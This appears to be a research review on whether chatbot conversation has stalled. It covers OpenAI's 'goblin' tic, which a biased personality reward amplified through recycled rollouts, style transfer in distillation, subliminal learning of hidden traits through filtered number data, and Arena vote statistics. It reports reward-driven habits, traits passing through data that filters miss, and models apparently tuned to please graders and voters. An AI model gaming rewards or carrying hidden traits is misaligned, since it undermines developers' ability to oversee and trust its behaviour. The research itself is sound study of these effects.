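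The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the conversation) to make the model act as a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

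The prompt alone didn't explain why the habit kept growing, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI then tracked how often the two words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data also found many examples containing the two words. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics too, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

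OpenAI describes the process as a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the model's rollouts, the attempts it generates during training.
4. Developers use some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered them out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and creature words were more common in it than in GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex to suppress them.

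Sampling error alone eventually erases most rare words, but here a reward made a rare word more common. Even a modest bias can do this. Under the selection formula for the phrase counter, if training kept replies with a certain rare word 40% more readily than other replies, the word would be about 2.7 times as common after three rounds. (The 40% is invented. OpenAI's 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature words, not the size of the advantage.)

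### How much the recycled text added

OpenAI measured the reward's bias, the rise in creature words with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the presence of those words in the fine-tuning data. It did not measure how much the last two steps of the loop contributed, saying only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a rewarded tic, especially if developers reuse the outputs. The further rise in GPT-5.5 fits the loop, but the biased reward may also have acted on that model directly. Training GPT-5.5 both with and without the creature examples would be a direct test of the loop's contribution.

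*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of what happens when models train on their own outputs. The researchers gave each of several small models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. Each model then answered questions about personal dilemmas. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers and repeated the process for many rounds.

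The traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the mystical tone held steady for at least 20 rounds. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth round. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, traits often grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original weights, this growth mostly disappeared. One model with the mystical tone ended up comforting a user with "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Its sentences had become short and repetitive, a style many chatbot users would recognise.

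These results suggest that recycled text would have preserved the goblin mentions and that the repeated reward caused most of their increase. However, the fine-tuning runs used ordinary samples of each model's answers. If OpenAI reused the rollouts with the highest rewards, every round of fine-tuning would have favoured goblins again, and recycling could have contributed more to the increase than these runs suggest.

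In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how habits learned under one system prompt spread to others. They trained 120 models, each on one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins in answers to all kinds of questions. Each model learned its habit under one of 15 system prompts, and they then tested it under the others. Habits spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The correlation between distance from the default and how little a habit spread was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

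When Llama-3.1-8B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 60% of replies under that prompt and 51% under the others. When it learned the habit under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, it mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, with a gap of 62 percentage points between that prompt and the others. This can be reconciled with OpenAI's report of a similar proportional rise with and without the Nerdy prompt, because a word can triple in both settings and still be far more common in one of them.

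Earlier training can also make a habit spread further. Zhao and colleagues first taught models the goblin habit with no system prompt. When they then taught the models to flatter the user under other prompts, the flattery spread more widely, and the gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a habit they learn under one personality may be harder to contain than it would be in a fresh model.

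They also found that they could confine a habit by adding a penalty for any change in how the model responds under its default prompt. For the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, goblins appeared in 6% of replies under other prompts, down from 51%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64%. A developer could use this method to give a chatbot a playful option without changing its ordinary voice.

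The goblin case shows that a reward for style can create a habit nobody wanted, and that text containing the habit can end up in a later model's training data. It is much weaker evidence about conversation in general. Overlong replies, and checklists given where a short question would do, can't be counted by searching for a single word, as goblins can. OpenAI also found the goblins while investigating complaints about overfamiliarity, but it doesn't report whether removing them made the model seem any less familiar. If anything, the model's metaphors became stranger with the habit, whereas under the popular explanation the model should have become blander.

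Goblins may also have been rare in simple exchanges. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written while users were still guessing at the cause, cites evidence of the habit in traffic from LM Arena, a site where people compare models. But its author tried for about an hour to get GPT models to mention a goblin in basic single-turn chats and failed. One user quoted in the post suspected heavy training on code, because engineers like to call strange behaviour "cursed". That guess was reasonable, but finding a better explanation required OpenAI's access to its own rewards. Outsiders usually lack that access, so they can seldom tell whether a habit comes from a biased reward or from recycled text.

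### Students that write like their teachers

Distillation provides cleaner evidence that style passes between models, because researchers can choose the teacher and hold the student fixed. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) first measured how distinctive models are by training a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on".

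When two different base models, Llama and Gemma, were fine-tuned on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, were fine-tuned, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. The synthetic data therefore largely determined the style, regardless of the base model.

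A style can pass from one model to another in a single round of training. If several developers fine-tune on text from the same popular chatbot, their models will come to sound alike. Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on text from the other chatbots and Phi-4, then gave it text from Grok, and it attributed 82.8% of that text to ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that Grok learned from ChatGPT, because the classifier had to pick one of the models it was trained on. Similar human data or similar preference training could produce the same resemblance.

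Rewording the text doesn't remove the differences. When another model paraphrased the five chatbots' answers, a classifier could still identify the source 91.4% of the time. Even with the words of each answer in random order, accuracy was 88.9%. A model's style includes its word choice and the content of its answers as well as its sentence structure.

Student models also pick up sentence structure from their teachers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) looks at recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns. Students reproduced their own teacher's recurring sequences more than those of other candidate teachers. The pattern held across model sizes and after the researchers removed formatting markers that students could have copied.

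*Asking Back* (2026), the most conversational example, tests a deliberate habit as a way to detect unauthorised distillation. A Llama teacher ended about 18% of its replies with a request for clarification. A Gemma student did so in 15.5% of replies and a Qwen student in 16.0%. A student from a third model family did so in about 32%, a rate 79% higher than the teacher's. So a student can exaggerate a habit after one round, although two of the three slightly weakened it.

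Distillation can also make behaviour less varied without removing any kind of behaviour entirely. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a coding agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a student trained on records of its work. The student used all the same kinds of action as the teacher, but concentrated more on a few of them. Entropy fell by 0.41 bits, equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally likely actions. The student's successful attempts were also less varied than its failures, so a developer who selects successful attempts might well reduce variety too. The comparison covers only one teacher and one student, and it measures how they carry out coding tasks, not how they converse.

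Developers can remove some of the more obvious habits before they reach a student, if they have noticed them. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that in a sample of 200 answers from a mathematics dataset, every answer by Llama-3.3-70B contained headings such as "Step 1", with about seven such markers per answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the sentence "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. According to the paper, earlier work showed that a carefully customised prompt for the teacher can suppress such markers during distillation.

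### Traits hidden in numbers

Some traits pass from teacher to student through data in which no reader could find them. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
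3. A filter discards any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

In the original experiments, a student picked up the teacher's preference if both started from the same model, but generally not if they started from different ones. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises. If teacher and student start with the same weights, under suitable conditions training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the one the teacher's weights moved in. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes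 a more specific mechanism, in which the student learns an internal adjustment that resembles the one behind the teacher's trait.

Tang and colleagues have since shown that a teacher can pass a preference to a student that doesn't share its starting weights, though the effect is much weaker. In many fine-tuning runs with small Pythia models, they compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median increase was 0.8 points.

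Text that is richer than number sequences may carry traits between unrelated models more easily. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits could transfer between models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden transfer can survive faithful paraphrasing. A developer who deletes every mention of goblins from a model's output may therefore still pass on its preference for them to the next model.

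But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights (a common shortcut called LoRA), but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% for a model without this training. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia when they fine-tuned all the weights, so LoRA isn't essential in every model.

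The hidden trait fades over many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) taught three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and started a ten-generation chain from each. Every generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on number sequences written by the one before. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because unusually many of their number sequences passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

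Subliminal learning therefore can't easily explain a habit that grows from version to version. It matters more because it limits what filtering can remove, particularly when a developer trains a new copy of a base model on an earlier copy's outputs, since the two copies then share the starting point that subliminal learning requires. Most conversational habits can pass to a student without it anyway, because they are plainly present in the dialogues that the student imitates.

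### Making synthetic dialogue more varied

If student models copy the dialogues they learn from, one remedy is to write better dialogues. *Beyond Mode Collapse* tries to make synthetic expert conversations as varied as real ones by planning each conversation before writing its messages. The plan is a sequence of moves, such as a tutor's question, a student's attempt and a correction. A language model then turns each move into a message.

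A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, writes the plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the plans with the highest reward, and can end up producing the same kind of plan every time. A flow network instead learns to produce each plan in proportion to its reward. If one plan has a reward of 3 and another a reward of 1, it should produce the first three times as often and still produce the second. For a plan $x$ with reward $R(x)$, training minimises

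$$\left(\log Z + \log P(x) - \log R(x)\right)^2$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that the network produces the plan and $Z$ is a number it learns along the way. The expression is zero when $P(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is exactly the proportional rule. In this study, the reward is high when the plan's overall statistics resemble those of real conversations and each move follows the last as it would in real ones.

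The researchers used two collections of human dialogue, one of mathematics tutoring and one of emotional support. They compared the flow network with two other methods, reinforcement learning on the same reward and having a language model write whole conversations from examples and a scenario. They ran each method with two language models and generated 1,500 conversations per collection with each model.

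The table shows the tutoring results with GPT-5.6-terra. Detectability is how well a classifier separates generated conversations from real ones, where 0 means it can't. Fidelity is how well the generated conversations stay within the range of real ones, and coverage is how much of that range they fill. For both, 1 is a perfect match.

| Conversations | Detectability | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
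| Real | 9.4 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Language model alone | 95.0 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning plan | 94.1 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Flow network plan | 71.5 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced plausible tutoring sessions, but nearly all were of one type. A flow network with the same reward covered more than three times as much of the range of real sessions, so the narrowing came from maximising the reward, not from the reward itself.

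The emotional-support conversations, which are closer to everyday talk, gave weaker results. With GPT-5.6-terra, coverage was 0.22 for the flow network and 0.06 for the language model. But the flow network's fidelity was lower, at 0.29 compared with 0.43, and 41% of the conversations were outliers, meaning they were further from the training dialogues than 95% of real conversations are. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, coverage was 0.50 for the flow network and 0.42 for the language model, and the flow network's fidelity was again lower.

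The researchers tested whether the variety was useful by training simple classifiers on the synthetic tutoring sessions and using them to predict whether real students' confusion was resolved. With GPT-5.6-terra, the classifier scored 0.65 when trained on sessions from the flow network, 0.50 when trained on those from the language model and 0.29 when trained on those from reinforcement learning, compared with 0.79 when trained on real sessions. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the dialogues or ask people how natural the dialogues sounded.

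The method also leaves the wording to an ordinary language model. In one comparison, Gemini wrote the messages for plans taken from real tutoring sessions. A classifier that ignored surface features could barely tell the results from real conversations (detectability was 2.7, compared with 1.7 for real ones). When the classifier could also use surface features, mainly message length, detectability rose to 44.5, compared with 2.0 for real conversations. For emotional support conversations, it reached 72.6. Even when the model follows a human's plan move by move, its messages differ measurably from human ones, and a model trained on them would probably learn that difference too.

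## User ratings and developers' statements about conversational quality

The popular explanation assumes that conversation has stopped improving while reasoning has continued to improve. The best-known complaints concern one company, OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, has twice acknowledged that they are partly right. Blind votes by users are a better test because they cover many developers and the users don't see the models' names.

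### Three complaints about ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold and asked for the old one back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. These users preferred GPT-4o's manner, but not necessarily because it was more natural. Some may have missed being flattered, since OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o a few months earlier because it flattered people too much.

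The second complaint was that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Asked about this feedback at a developer event in January 2026, Altman said, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and with "limited bandwidth" had neglected writing. The launch announcements fit this account. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a model that "feels more natural" to interact with, and GPT-5.2 mainly as a tool for spreadsheets, presentations and code.

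Altman's explanation is about priorities. It doesn't mention synthetic data or imply that training a model to reason damages its prose. A chief executive also has an interest in making the fault sound temporary. Still, companies rarely volunteer that a new product is worse than an old one, so the admission is fairly good evidence that the fault was real. Reviewers had noticed it too. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites one who complained of a "flatter tone" and of a model that lost earlier details when processing long documents.

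OpenAI updated the chat version of GPT-5.2 in February 2026. According to Aigazine, a small news site, the update scored 40 points higher than the earlier GPT-5.2 on Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, and did particularly well in conversations of several turns. Altman described it as "not a huge change". Developers can revise post-training in weeks, but pretraining a new base model takes far longer, so the quick recovery suggests that much of the problem lay in post-training rather than in a base model damaged by poor data.

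The third round of complaints came with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Keverenge reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that early testers had complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the model ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements. In a launch post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Altman called the new models very smart but wrote that OpenAI had more work to do to make them "nice to work with", and would prioritise this in its next releases.

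Mowshowitz found that most feedback was negative but that some people liked the model. After testing the model, mochongyu (2026) concluded that its many bad reviews were a little unfair, in *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤*, a review on the Chinese technology site ifanr.

Most of these complaints, such as looping or stopping early, are about how the model performs tasks rather than how it converses. The confusing responses are closer to a conversational fault. Mowshowitz also reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, which is closer to a conversational fault too, because a competent human partner responds to what the other person meant. He thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If so, the cause would be the reward used in training, but this is one user's impression.

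### How blind votes become scores

On Arena, a user types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. According to Contrary Research, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and excludes any vote cast after that. A user loyal to GPT-4o therefore can't vote for it by name, though they may recognise its style.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

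$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and GPT-5.2's 40-point gain means winning about 56% against the older version. Two models can be compared even if users never voted between them directly, because the ratings are fitted using their results against shared opponents.

Voters tend to like long answers with plenty of formatting, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Style control is a correction for this. It adds the difference in style to the fit:

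$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here $s$ is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, $x$ is the length of its answer, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters favour length. The formula has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes against another because its answers are longer, but the two split the votes evenly when the lengths match. Style control would remove the first model's lead of about 70 points and leave the two tied.

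This correction is useful for studying conversation because it stops a model from ranking higher just by writing longer replies. But length and format are part of what makes a reply natural, and the correction adjusts only for their average effect, so it can't distinguish a list that suits the question from one that would be out of place in a conversation between friends.

Arena uses the same technique to correct for other biases. Since March 2026, it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users voting in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. The fit now includes a term for each bias. According to the changelog, these contests also lean towards longer and harder prompts, coding and instruction following. Small talk is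 therefore only part of what Arena's text table measures, although Arena presents the table as a ranking for "everyday chat".

Developers can also tune a model to appeal to voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference (Willison, 2025). The publicly released version, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked 260th on the text table in November 2026. Above all, people vote for the answer they prefer, and Cheng and colleagues found that this is often the less human-like one.

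### GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 against their successors

One argument for a stall is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 still ranked in the top 20 in January 2026, long after newer models had passed them on reasoning tests. Earlier LMArena rankings make this plausible. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 came out, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* had GPT-4.5 tied for first with 1441 points and ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o tied for second with 1440. On LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) table of 5 December, GPT-4.5 was 11th and GPT-4o probably 13th or 16th. Only one OpenAI model ranked above GPT-4.5, which was by then more than nine months old.

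Neither of the older models was still in the top 18 on 8 April 2026, according to MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). OpenAI's three entries in the top 18 were GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to high (6th), the updated chat version of GPT-5.2 (8th) and GPT-5.4 at its standard setting (16th).

The tables Arena (2026) published on 22 November show how OpenAI's models compare with one another. Each column gives a model's rank among more than 420 models. "High" means the model reasoned at length before it answered.

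| Model | All text prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, version of May 2024 | 236 | 203 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 96 | 71 |
| ChatGPT-4o, version of March 2025 | 101 | 92 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 126 | 138 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 113 | 163 |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 79 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 108 | 145 |

These votes support the complaints. Both versions of GPT-5 rank below the version of GPT-4o they replaced, and the gap is much larger in creative writing than overall. GPT-5.1 closed the gap, but GPT-5.2 ranks below GPT-5.1. In creative writing, GPT-5.2 ranks 74 places below GPT-4.5, the model that Altman's questioner compared it with.

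GPT-4o appears in two rows, and the March 2025 version ranks more than a hundred places above the original. Willison had complained that this version was risky to build on because OpenAI changed it without warning. Updating an existing model can evidently change how people rate its conversation more than replacing it with the next model does.

Ranks exaggerate small differences in rating. In the December 2025 table, 13 points separated 20th place from 39th, so voters would have chosen the higher-ranked model about 52% of the time. A drop of 74 places in a crowded part of the table may therefore reflect only a modest preference among voters.

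GPT-4.5's score is also older. It had 14,644 votes in both October and December 2025, so voters had stopped seeing it, and its position relative to GPT-5.2 depends on votes comparing each of them with the same other models. If tastes have changed since voters rated GPT-4.5, the comparison is inaccurate by an unknown amount.

OpenAI's newer models have fallen behind its competitors'. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all joined Arena's text table during 2026, according to the changelog, but on 22 November no OpenAI model was in the top 15 overall or in creative writing. GPT-6.2 Astra was too new to judge. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the Arena tables, reports that it entered the web development table in 5th place and the agents table in 7th, but does not list it among the three models new to the text table.

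### Gains at Google, a plateau at Anthropic

The votes don't suggest that the whole field has stalled. The text table grew from 280 models in December 2025 to 427 in November 2026, and GPT-4.5 fell from 11th to 96th, so probably more than half of the new entries ranked above it. If its score is still close to the 1443 it had in December 2025, voters would choose the current leader over it about 62% of the time.

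The scores below are also from 22 November, with those for creative writing from Arena's separate table.

| Model | All text prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1518 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 1521 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1498 | 1490 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 1498 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 | 1501 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 1518 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 | 1525 |
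| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1458 | 1446 |

Google's models improved on both measures. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 5th overall in April 2026 to 24th in November. Two of the models that overtook it, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, score more than 30 points higher in creative writing.

Anthropic's overall scores barely moved between April and November. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 topped the table in April, and every Claude model in the November top ten is within about five points of it, which is less than the margin of error for the newest models. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 led the agents table by eight percentage points that same week in November. This resembles the pattern in the popular complaint, with large gains on technical work and none in the general vote.

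As answers get better, voters may see less difference between them, especially on easy prompts, and scores would bunch together even if the models were still improving. This can't fully explain the scores, since the leading Gemini models are about 20 points ahead of the Claude group.

Anthropic's results look better in creative writing. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in that category, 27 points above Opus 4.6, so voters would prefer the newer model's writing about 54% of the time. But the category uses only about a sixth of all votes, and Fable 5.2 was new. If the same share of Fable 5.2's votes were for creative writing, its margin of error there would be around 20 points. Opus 5.5, which had over three times as many votes overall, also scored well above the older Claude models, which makes a real gain more likely.

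Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have also improved but remain behind. IT之家 ranks Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 22nd overall with 1488 points and GLM 5.3, from Z.ai, 30th with 1482. Both companies have released many of their models under open licences. Voters would pick the leader over Kimi K3 about 56% of the time. In creative writing, they would pick the leader over DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 61% of the time.

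Google's scores rose in the months when OpenAI's models were falling in the rankings, though developers crawl much the same web. This would be hard to explain if model-written text on the web were making everyone's models worse at conversation. Each company's choices seem to matter more, and these may include what synthetic data it generates for its own models.

### Passing as a person for five minutes

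Arena voters pick the answer they think is better. A Turing test comes closer to measuring whether a model converses like a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen ran two randomised, preregistered experiments with separate groups of participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then judged which was the person. A machine indistinguishable from a human would be judged to be the person half the time.

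| System | With persona prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

The persona was a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With this persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Llama 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Without the persona prompt, the two models were about equally easy to identify, so the stronger model had an advantage only with the prompt.

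In an earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the interrogator had only one partner at a time. This format is easier for the machine because the interrogator can't compare it with a real person.

GPT-4o's result is the most surprising, given the August protests. In its default manner, it did slightly worse than ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. OpenAI updated GPT-4o after this study, so the version people wanted back differed somewhat from the one tested. Even so, people seem to have become attached to a model that most people could recognise as a machine, perhaps because of its warmth or familiarity rather than its human likeness.

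GPT-4.5's 36% reflects its default manner, not the limit of its ability. Developers have good reason to choose that default, because the persona's slang and short, offhand replies help in a guessing game but would annoy someone who wanted help with a tax form. A new release could therefore sound stiffer even if the model's ability to talk like a person had stayed the same or grown. The 2025 results predate GPT-5, so finding out whether that ability has stalled would require running the same game with current models, with and without a persona.

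### Why complaints and votes can disagree

People who dislike a new model have more reason to post about it than people who are content, so complaints are useful for identifying faults but are a poor measure of how common those faults are. The reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra also came largely from reviewers and heavy users, who give models long tasks that ordinary users rarely attempt.

Attachment to a familiar model is harder to dismiss as mere bias. In a blind test, Arena found that voters favour the company whose model wrote the earlier turns, which brand loyalty can't easily explain. Perhaps a reply in the same voice fits the conversation better. Anyone who has talked to GPT-4o every day for a year would then find its replacement jarring at first, even if a newcomer liked both equally. If this were the only cause, the complaint should fade as people get used to the new model. But Arena's voters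 often start new conversations, and they also rank GPT-5 below GPT-4o.

Users' expectations also rise. A reply that seemed very human in 2023 may seem formulaic three years later to a reader who has seen thousands like it, so models could seem to get worse without changing. Rising expectations can't explain the comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of each other.

Default settings also complicate comparisons between models. In its guide to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI says that the model writes more concisely by default and suggests that developers revisit old instructions to be concise, as Southern reported in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). A user who had told an earlier, wordier model to keep its answers short might get clipped replies from the new one and conclude that it had become cold. In April, GPT-5.4 ranked ten places higher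 with its reasoning set to high than at its standard setting, so two people who discuss "GPT-5.4" may have had quite different conversations.

### Stall, regression or gain

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did worse than older OpenAI models in blind votes, most clearly in creative writing, and Altman confirmed the regression in GPT-5.2. The regression was temporary, at least in the general vote, where OpenAI had models well above GPT-4.5 by April 2026. It is less clear whether creative writing has recovered as much.

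Anthropic's overall scores stalled between April and November 2026, though its creative writing scores probably improved. Google's models improved on both measures, and open-weight models now rank above GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4o that users fought to keep. If the premise means that people no longer prefer newer models' replies to older ones', it is wrong for the field as a whole.

It may still be right about conversation in a narrower sense. None of these votes separately measures rhythm, the length of a turn, or whether the user feels listened to, and the one experiment that asked people to pick out the human used models that are now well over a year old. The rankings are consistent with a user's report that a new model writes better stories but is no more natural to chat with.

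## Linguistic measurements of released models

Researchers count words, constructions and ideas in model output and compare the counts with human writing, which can reveal differences in language that blind votes don't measure. If recursive training had made models lose the rarer parts of human language, released models should rely more on common wording than people do, their answers to the same question should be more alike than people's answers, and both differences should grow from one version to the next. The measurements clearly support only the prediction about similar answers.

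### Constructions that slow readers down

The most recent measurements come from Clark and colleagues, who collected text from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models at different stages of training, two from Llama 3.1 and three from Olmo 3.

The models wrote in three settings:

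- In chat, 12 models each held ten conversations on topics such as getting a first dog or moving to a new city. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user, and most conversations ran to 12 replies.
- In coding, the nine larger models fixed bugs in five real software projects while the simulated user asked about the changes.
- For essays, all 14 models wrote ten answers to each of seven school assignments.

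For comparison with human writing, the researchers used film and television subtitles for chat, posts from the question site Stack Exchange for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. They counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or harder reading.

| Feature | Example from a model | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Word pair that never occurs in the human reference text | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" (Claude Opus 5) | Readers can't predict the next word |
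| Reduced relative clause, with "that" left out | "one of the best genres you could pick" (Claude Opus 5.5) | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" (Claude Sonnet 5) | Readers have to work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" (Claude Fable 5) | Readers expect a noun and have to reinterpret it |
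| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item" (GPT-5.6 Terra) | The subject doesn't fit the verb's usual meaning |
| Long distance between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" (Claude Sonnet 5) | Readers have to remember "guitar" until they reach "teaches" |

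All nine larger models used rare word combinations and inanimate subjects of this kind more often than the students did. In chat, most of them also produced text with more stacked nouns, more reduced relative clauses and longer distances between related words than the subtitles had.

In chat and coding, Clark and colleagues used the subtitles and the Stack Exchange posts to decide which word pairs were rare, so they couldn't score those texts for rarity. The finding about rare word pairs therefore depends on a comparison with students in grades 6 to 12. Experienced adult writers probably use more unusual pairs than these students, so comparing the models with them would show a smaller gap.

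The human texts also differ from the models' in subject, so the researchers added a second comparison. They used software to translate each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with ordinary wording. If a construction becomes rarer after this translation, the model had used it where a plainer alternative was available.

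In all three settings, almost all the larger models used rare word pairs more often than translated versions of their own text did. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and reduced relative clauses. Relative clauses that kept "that" showed the opposite pattern, so the models seem to leave out optional words. Translation makes any text more ordinary, presumably including human writing. But the Llama models' word pairs changed little or not at all, so translation alone doesn't explain the result.

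The differences were smaller in the essays than in chat and coding. Clark and colleagues suspect that the patterns build up over a long exchange, which would make them a bigger problem in conversation than in a single answer.

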